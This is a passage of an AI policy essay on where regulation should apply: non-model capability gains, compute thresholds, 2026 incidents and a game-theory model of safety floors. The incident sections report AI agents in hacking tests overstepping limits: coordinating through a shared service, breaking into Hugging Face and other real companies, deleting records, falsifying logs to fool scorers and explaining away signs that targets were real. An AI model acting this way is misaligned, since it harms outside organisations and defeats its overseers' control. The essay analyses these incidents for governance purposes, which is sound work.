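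*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses "non-model gains" to mean increases in capability that do not come from the base model. Nine of the 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if regulators moved some duties from developers to other firms. The term is slightly misleading because it covers fine-tuning for a narrow task, which changes a model's parameters.

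### Computing, tools and restricted assets

*Inference gain* comes from using more computation each time the model runs. The extra computation can go into one long attempt, in which the model checks and corrects its work, or into many separate attempts, from which someone picks the best. In 2025 a model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own draft answers. Testers have to stop each run at some point, so a pre-release score can understate what the model can do for users who run it with more computation.

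*Systems gain* comes from the tools, instructions and software around the model, which researchers call a scaffold or harness. A bare model can only produce text. A scaffold lets it run programs, keeps notes for it and controls when it tries again. Google's Big Sleep gave a model a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown software flaw, according to Goemans and colleagues. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold on Anthropic's Claude Code for a spying campaign. Most products built on a model add nothing dangerous. But a developer can't test every scaffold outsiders will invent, and anyone can copy a good design once it is published.

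*Asset gain* comes from data or equipment that the developer's testers don't have, such as a government's secret list of software flaws or its data on dangerous pathogens. Few organisations hold such assets, so this gain matters mainly for governments and anyone who steals from them. Developers and other outsiders can't measure the gain because they don't have the assets.

Goemans and colleagues also consider models that keep learning after release. Test results for such a model would soon be out of date because its parameters would have changed.

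### Two models and two systems

Suppose a regulator has 100 hacking tasks and treats a score of 60 or more as dangerous. It tests a weaker and a stronger model, each alone and inside an enhanced system with good tools and a large computing budget. These invented scores show three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Weaker model alone | Weaker model in the system | Stronger model alone | Stronger model in the system |
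|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model matters most | 15 | 25 | 70 | 80 |
| The system matters most | 15 | 65 | 30 | 80 |
| Each needs the other | 15 | 20 | 35 | 80 |

If the model matters most, the stronger model is dangerous on its own, and a test before release will show this. In this case, the system adds only 10 points to either model's score. These scores would support rules that focus on the developer.

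If the system contributes most of the capability, it adds 50 points to each model. Both models are then dangerous inside the system, though neither looks dangerous alone. A law that covered only the stronger model would miss the danger from the weaker one, so the regulator would do better to start with whoever builds the system.

The last row is harder to interpret. The system adds 5 points to the weaker model and 45 to the stronger one. On average, changing the model adds 40 points and changing the system adds 25, so a study that reported only averages would attribute most of the capability to the model. Yet a developer that tested the stronger model alone would see a score of 35 and think the model was safe to release. In this case, the duty can stay with the developer if the developer is required to test the model inside a good system. Frontier developers already try to do this.

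### What scaffolds add

For coding, most of the difference between AI agents seems to come from the model. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed public results from two sets of tasks. The effects of model and scaffold can be separated only in runs where the same model appears in several scaffolds and the same scaffold holds several models. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, had 35 such runs. In these, the model accounted for 81% of the differences in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the shares were 91%, 5% and 4%.

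The SWE-bench figures are rough, because the model's true share could be anywhere from 54% to 93%. They also don't come from an experiment, since the teams chose which model to put in which scaffold. Some pairings mattered more than the averages suggest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best score (53%) in one company's scaffold, where GPT-4o got one of its worst (26%, compared with 38% or 39% in two other scaffolds).

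In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models in each of five scaffolds and gave every combination the same 107 medical tasks three times. The model explained 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold 12%, the particular pairing of model and scaffold 12%, and chance differences between runs 18%. On tasks that involved finding a fact in a long patient history, the scaffold and the pairing together explained 40% of the variation.

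Often the scaffolds differed mainly in whether the model delivered an answer at all. On a set of clinical calculations, one model ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts in one scaffold but usually finished in two others. The researchers also built a scaffold and removed one part at a time. Without the part that summarises old work, the same model's success rate at using hospital and insurance websites fell from 44% to about 5%, mostly because its history outgrew the space available. A hospital that bought a good model in a poor scaffold might therefore receive triage advice late or not at all.

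Other studies attribute more of a system's capability to its scaffold. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a test on scientific problems, moving one model to a better scaffold raised its score by 11 points, while choosing a better model for the same scaffold added 5 or 6. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed accuracy and cost data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that, after allowing for price, scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on the same leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.

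These results conflict less than they seem to, because the model's share of a system's capability depends on which models a study compares. The model will look much more important in a study that compares a 2024 model with a 2026 one than in a study of two similar models. The models in *DeltaScience* were only 5 or 6 points apart, so a good scaffold could easily matter more than the choice of model.

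Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results also depend on their choice of baseline, a single general-purpose scaffold that may suit some models badly. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, used a stronger baseline. It measured how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model starts to fail. On this measure, Anthropic's elaborate Claude Code scaffold did no better with Claude Opus 4.5 than a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. OpenAI's Codex scaffold did no better with GPT-5 than METR's own scaffold.

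A bad scaffold can keep a good model from performing well, but replacing a scaffold that already works with a more elaborate one adds little. Newer models may also depend less on their scaffolds. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Part of that narrowing may come from the test, since a model that already solves three-quarters of the problems has less room to improve.

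### More computing at the time of use

Extra computing helps a great deal with some tasks and hardly at all with others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by AISI, gave six models much larger budgets than testers normally allow:

| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
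| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the usual limits are already high. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. Splitting the budget into ten separate attempts and counting only the best one raised the HealthBench success rate from 50% to 78%. But to benefit from this, a nurse would have to pick the best of ten suggestions herself, and a nurse who could do that would have little need for the assistant.

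Hacking gives a model more ways to check its own work, since an attack either succeeds or fails. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, frontier models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to tasks of about 14 hours. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, so the higher figure is an extrapolation. In a separate exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

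Spending more may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised success on a set of hacking challenges but did not meaningfully improve defensive work. The comparison covers only one test of each kind, so basing policy on it would be unwise.

These gains still depend on the model. AISI found that newer models got more out of a larger budget than older ones, which resembles the last row of the invented table. Better models can also make the extra budget unnecessary. AISI reports elsewhere that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, even with the 2.5-million-token limit.

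A regulator who sets a capability threshold therefore has to specify a budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the limit until a model stops solving harder tasks. Goemans and colleagues would ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. That is easier to determine than the model's absolute limit, but someone has to guess how much an attacker would spend. The developer can run the tests under either approach, so inference gain is a good reason to make the tests more expensive but a weaker reason to move the duty to someone else.

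### Whether weaker models can catch up

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most of the impressive systems gains in their examples came from frontier models or models close to them. A supporter of model rules can therefore accept the whole taxonomy and still conclude that the model is the best place to act, because even a clever scaffold achieves little without a strong model inside it. AISI's finding that newer models gain most from extra computing strengthens this argument.

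Goemans and colleagues reply that the danger also depends on how many people can reach a harmful level of ability. The best systems may always need the best models, but as widely available models improve, more people can combine one with a good scaffold and a large budget to do something that once required a frontier model.

Some of the best evidence for this reply concerns cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds. Each model's success rate differed by no more than 8 points across scaffolds, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, yet one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the most extreme cases, costs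 differed by a factor of around 100 at the same accuracy. If an attack costs $5 with one scaffold and $200 with another, the model is no more capable in the cheaper one, but more people can afford to try the attack repeatedly.

Lower costs matter only if a widely available model can do the dangerous task. The objection therefore seems right about who will first have a new dangerous ability, and the reply seems right about who will have it later. Neither shows that a scaffold could turn a small, old model into a serious threat. The 4-billion-parameter model caught up with o3-mini on reasoning tests, which are very different from breaking into a hardened network.

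### Compute thresholds as a filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticised compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the argument for policymakers. Thresholds rely on the assumption that more training compute means more capability, and more capability means more risk. Cohere disputes both steps. Better data, new architectures and improvements after the main training run can make a model more capable without much more compute, and the risk also depends on where people use it. Falcon 180B, for example, did worse than Llama-3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. The example slightly overstates the case, because the thresholds count computation rather than parameters, and a developer can train a small model on much more text.

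Cohere builds models, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its paper also suggested that no existing model was likely to reach the thresholds, but Caputo (2025) writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that GPT-4 and similar models already exceeded the EU's threshold.

Non-model gains add to Hooker's criticism because the thresholds ignore computing at the time of use. Take the 300-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Producing or reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a run of 50 million tokens uses roughly:

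2 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is less than a millionth of the training compute. AISI estimates that a budget of that size can increase the length of hacking tasks a system can complete from 2 hours to 14. Spending it would not bring any model closer to a legal threshold. It would be hard for a law to count this compute, because a popular chatbot uses far more of it on ordinary requests such as homework and recipes. Cloud companies might notice unusual patterns of use, but monitoring for them would raise the privacy problems already described.

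Caputo worried that laws based on training compute would soon lose their purpose, because leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs. Models have improved a lot since then, though outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. Caputo also expected the EU's AI Office to rely on the EU threshold more than a legal presumption warrants, because the office has too few staff to look at every model.

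Defenders of thresholds mostly see them as a filter that picks out models for testing, as in the two-stage plan described earlier. On this view, it doesn't matter much if a large model turns out to be harmless, because its developer has only paid for some unnecessary tests. Cohere itself accepts that compute has advantages as a filter.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but not to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones. If the system contributes more to capability than the model does, as in the second row of the table, the weaker model might never reach the threshold, and nobody would have to test it. The European Commission's power to add such a model to the upper tier helps only if someone notices the danger, and it still doesn't cover the firm that built the system. Goemans and colleagues suggest that firms whose systems are much more capable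 than the models inside them should run their own tests, but admit that those firms would be hard to identify.

### Measurements that would settle it

Existing studies mostly measure coding and report how much scores vary on average. But a regulator needs to know how well a given model can perform a dangerous task as part of the best system, because an attacker can choose that system.

A better experiment would run at least three models in the same set of scaffolds: one above the compute threshold, one just below it and an older open-weight one. Each combination would attempt the same hacking or biology tasks several times at several budgets. The testers would also have to keep the machines identical, since Anthropic found that a Claude model succeeded more often when the test environment had more spare computing resources, even though the model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same. They should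 publish each model's average result, its best result and the cost of that best result.

Retesting old models would also help. AISI could run a model from early 2025 in the best scaffold of late 2026, with a large budget, and compare the result with the model's score at release. The difference would show how much the original tests had missed. A gap of 5 points would suggest that one careful round of testing is nearly enough, while a gap of 40 would mean that developers should repeat their tests whenever scaffolds improve.

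Routine evaluations could provide some of this evidence with little extra work. Bulut recommends running every new model in one standard scaffold, and a few strong models in every new scaffold. Leaderboards would also need to record the scaffold's version and the number of attempts, which many do not.

Asset gain is the hardest to measure. A government could test a model in a secure facility with and without the government's secret data, and tell the developer only how much the score changed. Even that might reveal something about the data, and other governments' secret data could have quite different effects.

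The most important question for the law is how close older or smaller models come to the danger level when they run in their best systems. A threshold that selects frontier models for thorough testing will catch most of the danger if the older or smaller models stay well below that level, but even the most thorough testing of frontier models will not be enough if the others reach it.

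## At which stage recent harms arose

Capability tests show what could go wrong, but the serious incidents of 2026 are better evidence of where harm starts. They began at different stages. One began inside a laboratory, with a model that nobody planned to release. Several others arose from the way two companies set up a test. The rest involved finished systems used by soldiers and criminals. For each case, the questions are who could have prevented it and whether any rule would have made them do so.

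### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by running them as agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had also switched off safeguards used in its commercial models so that the results would show the models' full ability.

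*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next, based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software service. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

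OpenAI confirms in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent did most of this. Only a small number of staff used the model, and OpenAI never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to a short summary by Greenblatt (2026).

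At Hugging Face, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed AISI's Zero Energy test every time, repeated part of the attack after other agents had worked out how to do it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Testing one agent at a time would miss this, so cooperation between agents is another gain that a test of the bare model leaves out.

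OpenAI had several warnings. On 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. The company made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

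Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, after a separate alert about its internal systems.

So the harm began well before any release, and OpenAI was the company best placed to prevent it. Hugging Face had weaknesses, and some of its users had left login details exposed, but neither could have known that a laboratory's test was about to reach them. Which of OpenAI's decisions mattered most is less clear. Nearly all the records the outside investigators saw date from 7–13 July, the week OpenAI had asked them to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their remit did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI, and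 on the state suing it, for information about the missed warnings.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws were not written for AI and do not depend on a compute threshold or a product launch.

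Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has refused to give details. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. Its spokesman objected that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. That may be unfair to OpenAI, but it could have foreseen a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

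It is less clear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in, because that depends on whether the models deceived the company to get around its controls. The agents studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found some falsified output in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. But the falsified parts were small, mostly aimed at fooling an automatic scorer, and rarely seemed intended to deceive people. A lawyer could argue this either way, which is a problem for a rule with a 15-day reporting deadline.

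### Gaps in the law on internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a working AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system may write the company's code, run experiments or analyse its users' data. It often has fewer safeguards and more access than the public version, and can sometimes start training runs. The Hugging Face agents were at a slightly earlier stage, since they were taking a test and doing no useful work for OpenAI. Six months before the break-in, Kwon and Casper found that laws handle this boundary badly.

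The first gap Kwon and Casper identify concerns which activities a law covers. The EU AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use, and they think this would cover most models that a company uses internally. But the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system is sold or put into service, and OpenAI's research model seems to fit that exclusion. The Act covers GPT-5.6 Sol more easily because OpenAI sells it, and the EU's code of practice covers the whole life of such a model. European law may therefore have applied most clearly to the model responsible for about 5% of the activity.

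Under California's and New York's laws, a large developer has to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Whether OpenAI's use was extensive depends on whether one counts people or agents. Its research model had few human users, but the company launched tens of thousands of agents, on several models, for the ExploitGym tests.

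The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, has a larger gap. It would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model without taking part in a federal evaluation programme, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a model that a company kept in-house.

The second gap is timing, because companies change internal systems continually, without the version numbers and launch dates that customers expect. If a developer sent California quarterly summaries on 30 June and 30 September 2026, OpenAI's agents could have broken out, attacked Hugging Face and made headlines around the world between the two. The EU's code instead ties new assessments to material changes in a model's capabilities, but the provider judges what is material, so it could make many small changes and call each one minor.

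The third gap is that officials can't see what a company runs internally. If something goes wrong with a public chatbot, users complain and researchers investigate. With internal systems, a regulator that can demand documents must first know which company to ask and what to ask for. New York will require large developers to register, which will identify the companies but not their internal models. The break-in became public because the agents attacked somebody else. On 19 July agents also gained administrator-level control over part of OpenAI's own research systems, and if they had stopped there, outsiders might never have heard of it.

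Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as whether it works with reduced safeguards or can reach sensitive infrastructure. Both criteria would have applied in July. But the company describes its own system, and officials can't easily check the description. A compliance threshold based on the total computing a model uses internally would be easier to verify, but it could catch a harmless model that does a lot of routine work. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Kwon and Casper point out that nuclear plants have resident government inspectors, so regulators have solved the confidentiality problem elsewhere.

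### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth case among test runs that its first search had missed, and disclosed it on 9 September.

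Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's invented target, copied data about the company's users and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it in about an hour. The model then used a password from one of those systems to get into a security firm's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

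Irregular, an outside partner, supplied all four tests. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. The accountability horizon was as short as it can be, since the two firms were in direct contact and neither knew what the other had assumed. Anthropic accepts that either company could have checked the connections beforehand or watched the logs during the tests. The organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

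In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It revised this view in September and now attributes the incidents to both the faulty set-up and misconduct by the models, which it divides into biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude tended to explain away evidence that its surroundings were real, and it kept going when its actions could do harm. Anthropic regrets relying so heavily in July on what Claude said it believed.

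The change rests partly on an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model wrote more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter, and attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model carried on in most of its reruns under the same treatment, so its earlier decision to stop looks less reassuring.

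In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were correct, so the 30% figure is hard to interpret.

Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation would only have hidden the models' conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. A regulator who blamed only the set-up would leave the same model able to misbehave wherever it has legitimate internet access, including in many products.

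The commercial versions of these models have further safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked the three main incidents, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about its production safeguards and the Hugging Face attack. If this is right, the harm at both companies came from a capable model, missing filters and weak isolation together, and it arose in the tests that frontier laws encourage. A law that requires dangerous-capability tests should therefore set binding containment standards for both developers and outside testers.

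Few current rules would have covered the four Anthropic cases. Nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, so SB 53 probably did not require a report on any of them. The EU's rules for high-risk uses would not have applied to them either.

### The school in Minab

The deadliest and least certain of these cases is a strike that hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes how Palantir's Maven, a targeting system that uses AI, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

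Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). Nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether an AI suggested the school as a target, ranked it, summarised a file about it or had nothing to do with it.

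If the reports about old intelligence are right, the error resembles the outdated guideline in the triage example. A better model would not necessarily have helped, because the fault lay in the intelligence the military gave it and how carefully people checked the result. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, but at that pace a rule that merely requires human approval might achieve little.

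The military could have prevented the strike, but it is subject to hardly any AI law. The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and the White House's purchasing rules exempt national security systems. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, so they probably did not forbid a strike that a person had approved. The remaining constraints are the laws of war and the Pentagon's own procedures. A rule for this use would have to cover the age of the target data and the time allowed for review, and only a government could impose it on its own forces.

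### Attacks with cheap models

Criminals who use AI in cyberattacks break the law whichever model they use. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the NCSC did not consider them new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

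This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defences at the point of attack matter most. It also fits the earlier finding that a good scaffold can cut the cost of an attack without making the model more capable. A threshold aimed at the most capable models would not cover a cheap open model below it, and would have come too late for one already copied onto thousands of hard drives. Resold access is different because the developer or cloud company still runs the model, so it could look for accounts that behave like resellers and close them.

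The report is weaker evidence about future attacks. The attackers used nothing described as equal to Astra, and advice that stops nearly all of this autumn's attacks might stop far fewer from a model that can get through a hardened network unaided.

### What each approach would have reached

| Case | Where the harm began | Who could have prevented it | Rule that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Testing before release | OpenAI | Security and reporting duties on the developer that cover internal tests |
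| Anthropic's four incidents | Set-up of the tests, together with the models' conduct | Anthropic and Irregular | Containment standards that bind both firms, and tests of the model's conduct |
| Minab strike | Apparently in use, though the role of AI is disputed | The military, and possibly its suppliers | Limits on how armed forces select and check targets |
| AI-assisted attacks | Misuse of models already available | The attackers, their targets, and firms that sell or host access | Criminal law, security duties and checks on resellers |

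Capability thresholds work best for the first two cases, provided the duties start during development. OpenAI and Anthropic both knew that their models could hack, so they would have learned little from another test. They needed stronger containment and someone with the authority to stop a test after the first alarm. A company-level law suits such duties particularly well because it would apply whether or not the model was finished, released or even meant for release. But neither approach would do much about Minab, where the danger came from a weapon and a list of targets.

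Rules for deployed systems could cover a case like Minab if legislators were willing to include armed forces. They are also the obvious remedy for less dramatic harms, such as the false fraud findings of Michigan's MiDAS or bias in hiring tools. They would not cover either laboratory's tests unless they treated a developer as a user of its own model. Supply-chain duties would help with the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and with resold access, since in both cases one firm lacked information that another could have supplied. They would help less in OpenAI's case, because the company already had nearly all the relevant warnings.

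Liability can apply at any stage because it is based on the damage. California used it to act over a laboratory test, and Boone notes that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they blame on ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. States can bring such suits only once someone is hurt or at risk, and it is not yet clear that courts will agree with them.

### Why famous cases are a poor sample

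The table cannot be used to estimate what share of AI harm begins in laboratories. Half of its cases did, but they were included because they became famous, which has little to do with how common such cases are. Hugging Face's case became known because its staff noticed an intruder, and Anthropic's because the company looked for incidents and published what it found. A laboratory that never searches its records will appear to have had no incidents, even if some occurred.

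Unusually, Anthropic's searches give some idea of how many runs went right. The first found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and missed a seventh. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Automated checks flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude examined more closely, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The rate looks low, at least at one company that was checking its own work with its own model. But a laboratory with hundreds of millions of runs could still have several break-ins a year.

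According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. If California's figure is right, OpenAI alone has had more than 80 losses of control, most of them unknown to the public. Harms that arise in use are probably undercounted even more, because a rejected job applicant seldom learns that software was involved, and the woman in the triage example was never told.

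Public incident databases are meant to correct for this by collecting cases from the news, but they miss what the news misses, and the cases are hard to sort by stage. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in one such database, records three affected organisations and attributes the intrusions to misconfigured test environments. That matches what Anthropic wrote in July. But the entry omits the fourth incident and the models' own misconduct, so anyone using it to count causes would attribute everything to a set-up error. A database would be more useful to a legislator deciding where to place duties if it allowed several causes per incident and its maintainers updated old entries when companies revised their accounts.

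## How a rule on one actor changes what the others do

Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked whether their test machines had internet access, and neither did. Firms can also leave safety work to one another on purpose, particularly if the law requires only one of them to do it. A rule for the firms that build medical software might lead the developer of the underlying model to do less safety work, and the finished product could be less safe than before. Governments have a similar problem, because a country that restricts its own developers can't be sure that its rivals will do the same.

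### A game between a developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to work out when such a rule would make things worse. In the simplest version of their game, a developer builds a general-purpose model and raises its safety from zero to a level b₀. A specialist, like the integrator in the triage example, then adapts the model to one field and can raise its safety further, to b₁. Each extra unit of safety costs a firm more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms split the revenue, with a share d going to the developer:

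developer's profit = d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how much safety work costs each firm. A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either firm or both. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

The specialist moves last, so the solution starts there. An extra unit of safety brings the specialist (1 − d)·r and costs it 2c₁(b₁ − b₀). With no rule, it stops when the two are equal:

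b₁ − b₀ = (1 − d)·r / 2c₁

The specialist adds this amount whatever the developer has done, so each unit the developer adds raises the final safety by one unit. The developer gains d·r from that unit and pays 2c₀b₀, so it stops at b₀ = d·r / 2c₀. The final level is the sum of the two contributions:

b₁ = d·r / 2c₀ + (1 − d)·r / 2c₁

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from the paper. The example sets r = 2 and c₀ = c₁ = 1. It also fixes the developer's share at one half, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms bargain over that share after the regulator announces the rule.

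With no rule, each firm adds 0.5 and safety reaches 1.0. Revenue is 2, so each firm receives 1, spends 0.25 and earns 0.75.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.95, slightly below the 1.0 the firms would have reached without the rule. The developer can then stop its safety work and leave all of it to the specialist. Doing that work costs the specialist 0.9025 and leaves it a profit of just under 0.05, which is still better than quitting. The developer earns 0.95 because it has no costs. The rule has lowered safety from 1.0 to 0.95, an effect Laufer and colleagues call "backfiring".

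Any floor on the specialist between 0.75 and 1.0 has this effect. If the floor is below 0.75, the developer would lose more revenue by stopping than it would save, so nothing changes. A floor just above 0.75 is the worst, because safety then falls by about a quarter.

A floor of 0.6 on the developer alone works better. The specialist still adds its usual 0.5, so safety rises to 1.1.

A floor of 1.2 on the specialist alone raises safety to 1.2 but leaves the specialist with almost no profit. If the developer did nothing, the specialist would lose money and leave, so the developer adds about 0.1, just enough to keep the specialist in business. With floors of 0.6 on the developer and 1.2 on the specialist, safety also reaches 1.2, but the firms share the work equally.

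| Rule | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floor of 0.95 on the specialist | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Floor of 0.6 on the developer | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Floor of 1.2 on the specialist | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | about 0 |
| Floors of 0.6 and 1.2 on the two | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Both firms earn more with the two floors than with no rule, but a voluntary agreement to do the extra work would not hold. Once the developer has done its 0.6, the specialist can break its promise, stop at 1.1 and earn 0.85 rather than 0.84. That would leave the developer with 0.74, less than if it had never agreed. The developer expects this, so it does not agree. A law makes the promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. An enforceable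 contract could do the same if the firms could measure safety well enough to write one.

Floors can also be too high. If each firm has to add an amount x, each earns 2x − x². Earnings are highest at x = 1, fall to 0.75 at x = 1.5, the same as without regulation, and reach zero at x = 2, where neither firm has a reason to stay in the market.

### How general the effect is

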